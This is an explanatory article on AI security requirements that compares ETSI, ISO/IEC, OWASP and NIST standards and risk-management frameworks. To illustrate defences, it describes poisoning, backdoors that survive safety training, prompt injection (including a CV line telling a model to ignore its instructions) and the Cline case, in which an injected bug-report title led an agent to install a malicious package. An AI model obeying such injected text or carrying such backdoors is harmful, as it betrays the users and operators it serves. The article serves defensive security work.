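# Building security requirements into AI applications: standards, risk management and external assurance

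## What is a security requirement for an AI application?

An AI application is a software system in which at least one component, called the model, gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, programs that rank job applicants, and assistants that read and answer email. Any of these can fail by accident, but security deals with failures that someone causes on purpose. A security requirement states what the system, or the organisation behind it, must do or be to withstand deliberate interference, and it is precise enough for someone to check. Organisations take many of these requirements from published standards, choose among them by weighing risks, and sometimes have an outsider check whether the system meets them.

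### What there is to protect

Security engineers usually start from three attributes that a system has to keep while under attack: confidentiality, integrity and availability. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, takes its definitions of them from an older international vocabulary for information security. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people, organisations and processes cannot get at information. Integrity is accuracy and completeness. Availability means that those entitled to use a system can reach and use it on demand.

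Confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to AI applications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an email assistant that loses confidentiality without any break-in when an attacker's text prompts the model to forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. For integrity, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and the model scores the CV accordingly. For availability, Vassilev and colleagues report that hidden text in a source can tell a chatbot to begin each sentence with the marker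 that signals the end of a text, so the user receives an empty answer even though the service appears to be running normally.

The CV case stretches the traditional meaning of integrity, because the attack changed the system's behaviour without changing any stored record. Vassilev and colleagues therefore define an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to serve the attacker's. They also use "privacy" where traditional security uses "confidentiality", and for generative systems they add a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, distinguishes a narrow sense of AI security, which covers the three attributes, from a broad one that adds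 properties such as data quality, human oversight and explainability. The narrow sense is easier to turn into requirements, but the two overlap, since human oversight, for instance, also helps people notice an attack.

### How attackers get in

An attacker's options depend on which part of the system they can reach. Someone who can influence the training data can poison it to degrade the model generally, spoil its answers on a few chosen subjects, or plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave as the attacker chose only when a particular pattern or phrase appears in its input. Developers of large models gather text and images from all over the internet, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a few of the listed domains can replace what the developer will later download.

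Definitions of data poisoning differ, which affects later testing. CEN-CENELEC include tampering with material that a system looks up while it runs, such as a company's document store. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard already in force, mentions only training datasets in its definition. A tester using ETSI's definition could leave out the document store, although researchers have shown that a single crafted document in such a store can steer the system's answers.

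In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with the model itself. Many companies build on a model that another organisation trained, and an attacker can offer one that contains a backdoor. Fine-tuning the model on the company's own data does not reliably remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both such fine-tuning and additional safety training.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the trained model gets it wrong. This requires no access to training. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and well-known cases include stop signs that a vision model classified as speed limit signs.

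Prompt injection is the counterpart for systems that take instructions in ordinary language. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system, perhaps to override those the developer placed before the conversation. It is indirect when a third party puts the instructions in a web page, CV or email that the system reads, and the victim is then often the legitimate user. Vassilev and colleagues describe a kind of worm, an email that instructs the reader's assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the contact list.

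In extraction attacks, the attacker queries the model and learns from its answers. Depending on the method, the answers can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, parts of that data, the developer's hidden instructions, or enough about the model to copy it. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent this, because the information leaks through the finished product's outputs.

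### Why ordinary software security is necessary and not sufficient

Bezombes and colleagues argue that AI is in essence software, so what applies to software can apply to AI. An intruder with an administrator's password does not need adversarial examples, and the ENISA study notes that conventional attacks can do more damage than AI-specific ones. CEN-CENELEC leave conventional security outside the scope of their draft only because other standards cover it, and those requirements still apply.

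Security requirements are hard to write for an AI application because its correct behaviour is hard to specify. The author of a payroll program can say what the right output is for any input, and a tester can check the program against that. Nobody can do this for a model that recognises pedestrians, because developers train such models when they cannot write down the rule. Testers cannot try every input, and small changes in an input can produce large changes in the output. Some errors are also normal in machine learning, so a wrong answer is not by itself a sign of attack. Vassilev and colleagues found that the widely used learning algorithms do not yet have security proofs comparable to those for some cryptography. They describe most defences as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work.

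Language models add a further problem because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. David C calls the comparison dangerous. Database developers eventually fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a user's text as a command. A language model has nowhere to put an equivalent barrier, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the flaw completely. The two sources disagree less than it appears, since the taxonomy's comparison is about the cause and David C's objection is about the remedy. Both recommend designing applications on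 the assumption that some injections will succeed.

Repairing an AI application also differs from repairing ordinary software. When the flaw is a coding error, the developer corrects some lines and ships an update, and public vulnerability databases assume this kind of repair. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, argue that these databases suit static flaws in code but miss weaknesses that come from training data, model architecture or the learning algorithm. Such a weakness may have no single location. To remove the influence of bad records exactly, a developer has to retrain the model from the beginning or from an earlier saved state, while methods that need less computation only approximate the result. Blocking a known malicious phrase helps little when an attacker can keep rephrasing it. The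 company running the application may also be unable to fix the underlying weakness, because somebody else trained the model and supplies it, with the same weakness, to many other customers.

### From attribute to evidence

People who discuss AI security often use five ideas as if they were interchangeable. An attribute is the property worth keeping. A requirement is the checkable statement about it. A control is a safeguard, technical or organisational, that someone puts in place to meet the requirement or reduce a risk. A test is a procedure for finding out whether the control works or the requirement holds, and assurance evidence is the record that lets another person rely on the answer. (Usage is not uniform. In the CEN-CENELEC draft, "control" covers only measures that contain the consequences of an attack, and prevention and detection have separate names.)

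For example, integrity is a security attribute of a model file that a developer passes to other companies. One ETSI requirement that supports this attribute is that developers shall release cryptographic hashes for such components. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The control is the published hash together with a check that the receiving company's software runs before loading the file. To test the control, an engineer alters one byte in a copy and sees whether loading stops. The evidence is a dated record of the test, with the file version, method and result, which a customer or auditor can read months later.

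Even in this simple case, the links can fail. The developer meets the requirement by releasing the hash, even if no recipient ever checks the file against it. If someone poisoned the model before the developer computed the hash, every later check will succeed even though the model contains a backdoor. A matching hash is evidence that the file has not changed since its release, but not of how the model will behave, which is what most people would take "integrity" to mean.

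### What a standard is, and what its verbs mean

Many requirements come from technical standards. The drafting rules shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). ISO and IEC set standards for worldwide use, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI set them for Europe. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt international texts under standing agreements. Their members are national standards bodies, which receive drafts for comment before a text becomes final. AI guidance from NIST, a US government agency, is voluntary. Standards are also voluntary, and become binding only when a law or contract refers to them.

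In a standard, the verb in each provision shows whether it is binding. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company has to meet to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, while ISO and IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as national conditions or laws of nature. Under the ETSI standard, developers *shall* test the systems they release as part of a security assessment, but they *should* use independent security testers, so a company can conform without any outsider having examined its product. ETSI does not put requirements in its technical reports or guides, so a buyer who asks a supplier to "comply" with one has not defined what the supplier has to do.

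ISO/IEC also say that a requirement must be objectively verifiable, and they rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Where possible, it should describe performance instead of design. In their example of a table, a design requirement specifies four wooden legs, whereas a performance requirement sets a load and a stability test without specifying the legs. For an AI application, a design requirement might prescribe an input filter, while a performance requirement might limit how many attacks from a specified set may succeed.

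Performance wording seems better suited to a fast-moving technology, but it depends on having an agreed test. ISO/IEC concede that such tests can be complicated, long and costly, and they forbid drafters to specify a product's reliability where no known method can verify it in a reasonable time. Agreed tests are hard to establish in AI security. Bezombes and colleagues observed in 2023 that research results were often not comparable, which left it unclear what worked under what conditions. ETSI has a mandatory provision, worded with "shall", that AI systems be designed to withstand adversarial attacks. The goal is right, but the provision doesn't specify how many attacks, or of what strength, a system has to survive. The difficulty of testing is probably one reason so many AI security provisions prescribe activities, such as assessing threats or keeping records, which an assessor can at least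 confirm took place.

Buyers easily miss that some standards address a product or system, while others address how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 15408 supports the evaluation of particular IT products with security functions. ISO/IEC 27001 concerns an organisation's management of information security, and ISO 9001 its management of quality. The ISO/IEC procedural rules (2021) give management-system standards identical clause titles and common core definitions, so a firm that has built its procedures around one can extend them to another, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI. But Bezombes and colleagues stress that compliance with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 applies at the level of the organisation. A company with a valid certificate can still operate a chatbot that leaks its customers' files. Identifying the measures the chatbot needs requires an analysis of that system.

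### Risk and residual risk

Such an analysis is about risk, which CEN-CENELEC define, following the EU's AI Act, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Controls can reduce either one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an email assistant receives 200 messages a month containing injected instructions and that a filter stops 99 per cent of them, so two get through. If the assistant can only draft replies for a person to read, those two can do little harm. If it can open company files and send mail unsupervised, either message could cause a serious leak. The filter lowers the probability of harm by the same amount in both cases, while removing the assistant's ability to send mail would lower the severity.

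Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and someone has to accept it or change the system. In this example, the estimate of two messages a month is almost certainly too low, because the 99 per cent describes only the attacks that somebody tried against the filter, and real attackers will adjust their wording until something works. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls, and requires developers to tell the companies that run their systems about threats the developers cannot resolve. Those companies must in turn inform their users. No general document can settle how much risk is tolerable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it depends so heavily on the application. David C says that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk from prompt injection, the system may not be a good use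 for a language model.

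## What do AI security standards ask for?

EN 304 223, the ETSI standard behind several of the examples above, began as advice from the British government. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British trade association techUK, traces the standard to the UK's Code of Practice on AI cyber security, on which the government consulted in 2024. It also cites guidelines on secure AI development from the National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart, CISA, as a source. ETSI first issued the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and, after a three-month approval procedure, adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. The definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the UK code.

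The change of status required national standards bodies to publish or endorse ETSI's standard, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard, by 30 September 2026. Companies do not have to follow it, and its Estonian catalogue entry lists no EU directive or regulation behind it. In January 2026, techUK expected the UK to revise its own code to match the European text.

### Who has to do what

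ETSI groups 13 principles into five phases of a system's life and divides them into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 are recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Raise awareness of AI threats; design for security; evaluate threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate | 31 | 22 |
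| Deployment | Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | Provide updates and patches; monitor behaviour | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 2 |

Fewer provisions are binding once a system is running. In the maintenance phase, developers must provide security updates where possible, notify operators of them, and have contingency plans for risks that no update can fix. Operators must deliver the updates to end-users and keep logs. The other five provisions in that phase are recommendations, including monitoring for gradual changes in the model's behaviour. The share of binding provisions also varies by subject. All six provisions on the supply chain are binding, compared with two of the six on testing and one of the five on human responsibility.

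Most of the duties fall on three parties. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators, including contractors working for a client, deploy or maintain one. Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own complaint records and runs the resulting chatbot holds all three. ETSI says some developer provisions are "less applicable" where open-source models are involved, but does not list them. End-users have one explicit duty, to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access, which is odd because members of the public who use a chatbot do not claim conformance with a standard.

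The weak point in this division is the flow of information from developer to operator. Operators must test a system before they deploy it, with the developer's support, and developers must document the system's design. But ETSI only recommends that developers share this documentation and the findings of their own tests, although they must report threats they cannot resolve. An operator may therefore have little information to guide its testing, unless its purchase contract requires the developer to share more. ETSI does require an operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the justification with end-users.

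### Seven provisions, and how an assessor could check them

Some provisions require a record that an assessor can ask to see. Under provision 5.2.1-1, developers, custodians and operators shall keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how these depend on one another. If a component is reported as compromised, the inventory helps the company find every product that contains it. An assessor can test whether the inventory is comprehensive by picking a model from the running system and checking that it is listed. But ETSI does not define "asset", so two firms could reasonably disagree about whether to list a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model).

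The requirement to release cryptographic hashes for model components (5.2.4-1.2) is even easier to check, because the hash is either there or missing. However, ETSI doesn't specify an algorithm, so a developer could pick an obsolete one for which attackers know how to construct two files with the same hash. The stated purpose is to let recipients verify that a component is authentic. For that, the hash needs to reach them by a different route from the file, because an attacker who controls the download page could otherwise replace both. Recipients also have a related duty, since 5.2.1-2 requires all three parties to have processes and tools for authenticating their assets.

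The binding requirement to document public training data depends on a detail that is only recommended. Developers who use public data shall document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2). ETSI requires this because developers tend to discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all. When someone later reports a poisoned source, a developer can use the record to check whether its own dataset included that source. The record must be precise for this to work, but ETSI only recommends that precision: developers *should* note at least the source, such as the address of each page, and the date and time of collection (5.2.4-2.1). The time matters because an address that changes hands may hold honest text in March and an attacker's text in June. A developer who writes "public web pages, collected during 2025" and adds a line on how it obtained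 and uses them has arguably met the "shall", but the record is nearly useless for checking whether a poisoned source was in the dataset.

ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions to support compliance, incident investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities (5.4.2-1). An assessor can test this by performing an action and checking that it appears in the log. ETSI doesn't specify which actions to log, how long to keep the entries, or whether to include the material that the model read. That material matters in prompt injection cases, because investigators can't tell from the log why an assistant forwarded a file unless the log also includes the email that contained the instruction. ETSI recommends but does not require that operators analyse their logs (5.4.2-2), so a company can conform even if nobody reads them until something has gone wrong.

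Provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to grant an AI system that interacts with other systems or data sources only the permissions its functions require, and to assess the risk of granting them. An assessor can export the list of permissions and ask which function needs each one, but inspection can't fully settle whether a permission is necessary, because that depends on how the company describes the functions. An assistant that "helps with email" might need only to read messages, or it might also need to send and delete them, and a company that describes its product broadly enough can justify almost any access. Even so, this is probably the most useful provision in the standard against prompt injection, because an attacker who manipulates the model can't make it use a permission the system lacks.

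Before release, developers must ensure that all their models, applications and systems have been tested as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1). An assessor can confirm this from a report. ETSI doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is needed, so a developer could find serious flaws, release the product anyway and still meet this provision, although it would have to warn operators about the unresolved threats. The recommendation to use independent testers, mentioned earlier, adds that they should have technical skills relevant to the system (5.2.5-2.1). ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again (5.4.1-2).

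Provision 5.1.2-2 leaves the most to judgement. It requires developers and operators to ensure that an AI system is designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, but ETSI specifies neither an attack strength nor a pass mark. For an image classifier, ETSI could have specified the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel and the share of altered images the model must still classify correctly. For a language model, it would have to specify how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker may adapt after each failure, and what counts as a success. The range of attacks covered is also uncertain, because ETSI defines an adversarial attack as one that uses specially crafted inputs, yet also defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack.

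That leaves an assessor with two poor readings of "withstand". If it means that no attack ever succeeds, probably no application built on a language model conforms, because it may not be possible to prevent prompt injection entirely. If it means that the company took some precautions, nearly every application conforms. A sensible assessor would probably ask for the company's own threat model and targets and check the test results against those, which lets the company decide how demanding the assessment is.

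ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of practical solutions for each provision, including about a page on 5.1.2-2. It is a technical report written for the April 2025 specification, and its list of the verbs it uses omits "shall", so its examples can inform an argument about conformance but not settle it. ETSI leaves the method of evaluation to a separate specification, TS 104 216.

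The standard's text doesn't justify the claim in ETSI's (2026) announcement that organisations could have "full confidence in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy, and secure by design". The claim came from Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee responsible for the standard. ETSI itself warns that some risk remains despite controls, and a company could satisfy every provision that an assessor can inspect while running a chatbot that a competent attacker defeats in an afternoon. The standard is still useful as a minimum, especially for firms that had no inventory, logs or disclosure policy before. The same announcement promised a further report on generative AI, TR 104 159, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary, but it is another technical report, so those specifications will only be advisory.

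### Explaining threats: ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090:2026 offers guidance and contains no requirements to conform to. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, gives the standard's publication date as 14 October 2026. The standard aims to inform organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems about what AI-specific attacks could do to them and how to detect and mitigate those attacks.

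According to a summary on ISO27001security, an independent website about information security standards, *ISO/IEC 27090* covers at least a dozen threats. They include data and model poisoning, evasion, model theft, prompt injection, attacks that reveal training data, and output injection, which exploits weaknesses in a system already in operation. Each threat gets about a page, with a description, the possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate the attack. One clause explains how mitigations interact with threats and with one another. An annex maps the attacks to the life cycle and to the assets they affect, so an engineer responsible for a document store, for example, could look up which attacks concern it.

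ISO27001security also criticises the document's emphasis on detection, which seems to imply that controls cannot respond to an attack nobody has noticed. This is generally untrue of passive safeguards. For example, withholding a permission from a system works just as well against an unnoticed attack. The summary adds that the document largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. Leaving out accidents is defensible in a text about deliberate attacks, but leaving out insiders is more serious because an employee with access to training data or model files can poison either without getting past any outer defence.

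Engineers who want this kind of explanation without buying the ISO text can read OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free 383-page guide. OWASP, an open community that publishes advice on software security, says the guide shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act.

### Itemised checks: the OWASP verification standard

The same community produces a third kind of document, a catalogue of individual checks. The current stable version of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, version 1.0, came out in 2026 and contains 191 requirements. Its 12 chapters range from training data and input validation to monitoring and the security of agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools). OWASP modelled it on its older checklist for web applications. AISVS doesn't meet the ISO/IEC definition of a standard, because no recognised standards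 body approved it. A customer can still make it binding by citing it in a contract, and OWASP suggests using it in procurement.

OWASP's requirements are drafted differently from ETSI's. Each is supposed to be something a person can verify, test and implement, and *Preface*, from a pre-release copy, excludes subjective or aspirational guidance. OWASP gives C9.4.3 as an example: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys or passwords an agent uses to prove its identity to other software. An assessor would look for the schedule, then check the records for evidence that the old credentials stopped working on the planned dates. This is much more definite than "withstand adversarial attacks", but the requirement does not specify how often the credentials must change, so a company with a five-year schedule could pass.

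One check in the pre-release chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* lists what a test suite should contain: prompts written by people playing the attacker, attempts to bypass the model's restrictions, and checks for disallowed content. An assessor could open the suite and see whether all of these are present. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 does not specify a test suite that an assessor could inspect in this way.

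OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends it as the minimum target for most systems in production. Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure, where the operator should expect sophisticated attackers. An accompanying wiki lists the attacks each requirement addresses, the steps and evidence for verifying it, and notes on immature tools and open research questions. Citations should include the version number, because OWASP may renumber the list and treats an unversioned citation as referring to the latest text. A contract that cites only "C9.4.3" could therefore end up referring to a different requirement from the one the parties agreed to.

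### One threat in three documents

*The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post about a draft of the OWASP standard, describes a case of indirect prompt injection. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how an attacker could compromise the releases of Cline, an AI tool for programmers. The attacker opens a public bug report with an instruction in its title. A Claude model that processes the reports follows the instruction and installs a malicious software package. The package tampers with a store of files that the project's automated jobs reuse, which lets the attacker reach the credentials for publishing Cline's extension to its users.

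An engineer building a similar bug-sorting agent might turn to ETSI's standard. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of its 72 provisions mentions the attack by name. Its examples for threat modelling are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (the last two extract information about training data). An engineer who worked only from these examples could miss indirect prompt injection. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers to check and sanitise data and inputs "when designing the model", which is hard to apply to a bug report that arrives long after someone else designed the model.

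The permissions provision helps much more. An engineer who applied it strictly would question whether a program that sorts bug reports needs to install packages or alter files that the release process will later use. Denying either permission would have broken the attack chain in Khan's demonstration, even with the model fully deceived. But the engineer has to make that connection alone, and ETSI's text offers no test to check the decision.

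The engineer would find prompt injection named in ISO/IEC 27090, with an explanation of how the attack works, what it can lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. This makes it the best of the three starting points for someone new to the attack. The clause on interactions should also discourage the engineer from treating each defence in isolation. But the engineer still has to choose the measures and decide when they are good enough, and a manager who prefers to ship without them would not breach the standard.

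The OWASP checks come closest to instructions for building and testing. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, by Beard, summarises them for security managers. Beard works for LRQA, which sells this sort of testing. Several checks concern the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. They include using only approved servers, authorising access to each tool separately, and screening tool output for indirect prompt injection before it reaches the model. Other checks require human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools, limits on how long an agent can run, and a way to stop it.

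An engineer can turn each of these into a test. For the screening check, the engineer plants an instruction in a tool's response and sees whether the software catches it. For the approval check, the engineer tries to make the agent install a package and sees whether it waits for a person's approval. The second test gives the firmer result. A screen that catches one planted instruction may miss the same instruction in other words, and Beard's summary of the check includes no figure for how much the screen must catch. An approval step does not need to recognise malicious wording, but it does depend on someone having classed package installation as high-impact and on the approver paying attention.

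Which check applies also depends on how the text reaches the model. If the bug report's title arrives through the protocol, the screening check applies. If a script pastes the title straight into the prompt, the engineer has to use the chapter on input validation instead. Itemised checks generally have this weakness because they are precise about the designs their drafters had in mind and can miss a system built differently. ETSI's broad wording on permissions covers both routes.

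Beard concludes that AI security is becoming measurable. That seems right for whether controls are present, and measuring this is a real improvement over a policy document. It is much harder to tell from a list of passed checks how well those controls resist a persistent attacker.

The documents also don't determine how much of this the bug-sorting agent needs. OWASP tells organisations to choose a level based on the system's risk profile, but states that its standard provides no method for assessing risk. ETSI has operators consider several factors when applying controls, including cost and their own tolerance for risk. Two companies could therefore build the same agent from the same documents but give it different permissions, because one considered the risk to its publishing credentials and the other considered only the bug reports.

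## How does risk management decide which requirements apply?

Risk management is a procedure for making judgements like those of the two companies before an attack happens, and for recording who made them and why. It can't guarantee that the judgements are good, but the record lets colleagues and assessors challenge specific decisions and the reasons for them.

### The risk management cycle

The main international guidance on AI risk management is ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023). It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and adds AI-specific advice where needed.

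A company following this guidance for the bug-sorting agent would start with the context: what the agent is for, who can reach it and what it connects to. The most important facts here are that any stranger can file a bug report and that the agent can alter files the release process later uses. The company would also set its risk criteria, the thresholds for judging each risk, at this stage, because a team that waited until the agent was finished could choose thresholds it happens to pass.

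Next, the company identifies the risks. An entry such as "prompt injection" is too vague to act on, so the company writes a scenario with an attacker, a route and a consequence. For example, a stranger puts an instruction in a report's title, the agent installs a malicious package, and the package gains access to the credentials for publishing the software. Attack taxonomies help the team notice scenarios it would otherwise miss. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2026), open for comment until 18 December, focuses on attacks on agents.

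In the analysis, the company estimates how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do. The agent will often give a report the wrong label, which does little harm. Theft of the publishing credentials is probably much rarer, but it could put malicious software on every user's computer. In the evaluation, the company compares these estimates with its criteria and decides which risks need action. ISO/IEC use "risk assessment" to mean identification, analysis and evaluation, while ETSI's definition also includes mitigation. A contract that calls for "a risk assessment" should therefore state whether the supplier also has to fix what it finds.

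Treatment follows. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists four options, and the bug-sorting agent offers an example of each:

- **Avoid:** the company sorts reports with fixed rules and no language model.
- **Reduce:** it withholds the agent's permission to install packages.
- **Transfer:** it buys insurance, or negotiates a contract under which a supplier pays for certain losses.
- **Accept:** it lives with the occasional wrong label, because a person can correct it in seconds.

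Transferring the risk is the easiest option to overrate, because an insurer can reimburse the company, but users who installed the tampered software still have it on their computers.

Risk treatment also produces requirements. A decision to reduce the risk of stolen credentials becomes "the agent's account shall not be able to install packages", which an engineer can test quickly. Many teams don't turn their decisions into requirements this testable. Even NIST's example of a system requirement, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", would fail the ISO/IEC drafting rule on verifiability, because it doesn't specify what result would count as a failure.

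Someone with authority then accepts the remaining risk, and the company reviews the whole analysis as the system changes. ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat their threat modelling and risk management when they introduce or update a setting or configuration option. Even a change as small as letting the agent close reports as well as label them could require this.

### How the main frameworks arrange the work

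ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so a company can't claim to conform to it. The European standards body CEN adopted the text unchanged in February 2024. CEN's *Information technology* (2024) notes that in ISO 31000 a risk can be a good or bad deviation from an organisation's objectives, whereas some other standards, such as safety standards, use the word only for possible harm. Under the broader meaning, a manager could weigh the money an agent saves against the chance of a breach and call the overall risk acceptable. Security teams should therefore say which meaning they are using.

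The US counterpart is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework that covers safety, fairness, privacy and other concerns besides security. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers setting policies, responsibilities and risk tolerance, "map" covers describing the system's context and possible impacts, "measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers setting priorities and responding. Most organisations would start with "govern" and then "map", but NIST allows any order and says the actions are not a checklist.

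The two frameworks cover much the same steps under different headings:

| Step | ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Clause 6.3 | Map 1 and 2 |
| Identification | Clause 6.4.2 | Map 4 and 5 |
| Analysis | Clause 6.4.3 | Map 5.1; Measure 1 and 2 |
| Evaluation | Clause 6.4.4 | Manage 1.1 and 1.2 |
| Treatment | Clause 6.5 | Manage 1.3, 2 and 3 |
| Acceptance | Clause 6.5, as a treatment option | Govern 2.3; Manage 1.3 and 1.4 |
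| Review | Clause 6.6 | Govern 1.5; Measure 3; Manage 4 |

Neither framework contains many security requirements. NIST divides its functions into 72 detailed outcomes, and only one, Measure 2.7, is specifically about security and resilience. Under this measure, the organisation evaluates and documents both. NIST refers readers to its general cybersecurity guidance for safeguards.

ISO/IEC 42001 differs in that organisations can be certified as meeting it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Clause 6.1 requires a risk assessment, and CEN's page on the draft European adoption, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, presents ISO/IEC 23894 as a source of methods for it. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine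 objectives, and Annex B explains how to implement them.

The organisation records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. A company that buys all its models might exclude a control on model development because it develops none. If it later starts fine-tuning models, an auditor can see from the statement that this reason no longer holds, which a bare list of controls would not show. Like other management-system standards, ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation, so one statement could cover forty AI systems. The standard also leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law, as Dhiman notes.

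NIST is revising its framework. It reports that in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not change the outcome on security. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces a concept note, released on 7 April 2026, for a version aimed at critical infrastructure operators. Readers may have trouble finding the newer material because the US administration now calls AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name.

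The international texts have changed less. OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), a catalogue entry updated in July, still pairs the guidance with the 2018 edition of ISO 31000. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, a draft in its approval phase, will cover sources of risk, analysis, treatment and controls.

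### Starting from a baseline or from the system's own threats

A company can either adopt a baseline that applies to every system, such as ETSI's standard, or derive requirements from the threats to a particular system.

The case for a baseline is that it works even when the company is bad at predicting attacks. A team that has never heard of poisoned models will still keep an inventory and publish hashes if the baseline requires them. Baselines also take little effort to apply, and a buyer can make the same demands of every supplier and compare the answers.

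The typical failure of security standards is to require controls that a particular system doesn't need. For example, ETSI requires organisations to have *all* staff maintain awareness of the latest AI-related security threats. That makes sense in a software company, but a furniture factory whose only AI system forecasts timber orders would have to brief its upholsterers on attacks they will never be able to notice. This wastes money, and people who sit through pointless exercises may stop taking the useful ones seriously.

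Deriving requirements from threats avoids this waste and can uncover problems that no general list would mention. Suppose a company uses a model that accepts both text and images in a product that needs only text. An analyst who traces the routes into the system would notice that the image input gives attackers an extra way in for no benefit, and would require the developers to switch it off. (ETSI's baseline does oblige developers to manage the risk from superfluous functions, but someone still has to find them.)

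This approach typically fails when analysts underestimate a risk. They may not know about an attack, or may think it far-fetched. They also have a conflict of interest, because they often want the product to ship and a low estimate means less work. The second company in the bug-sorting example could have carried out every step of the cycle and still left its credentials exposed, because it never wrote down the scenario in which a bug report leads to their exposure.

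A company is more likely to notice a needless control than a missing one. A needless control appears in the budget every year, and someone eventually asks what it is for. When a company underestimates a risk, it writes no requirement, so it has no control to test and no record for an auditor to question. It may discover the gap only when an attacker exploits it. A company should therefore demand better evidence for dropping a baseline control than for adding a new one.

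Dhiman finds a similar difference between the AI Act, which assigns risk levels largely from a list of intended uses, and the NIST framework, under which organisations assess risk in context. Dhiman cites critics who argue that the Act's fixed categories may misjudge risk.

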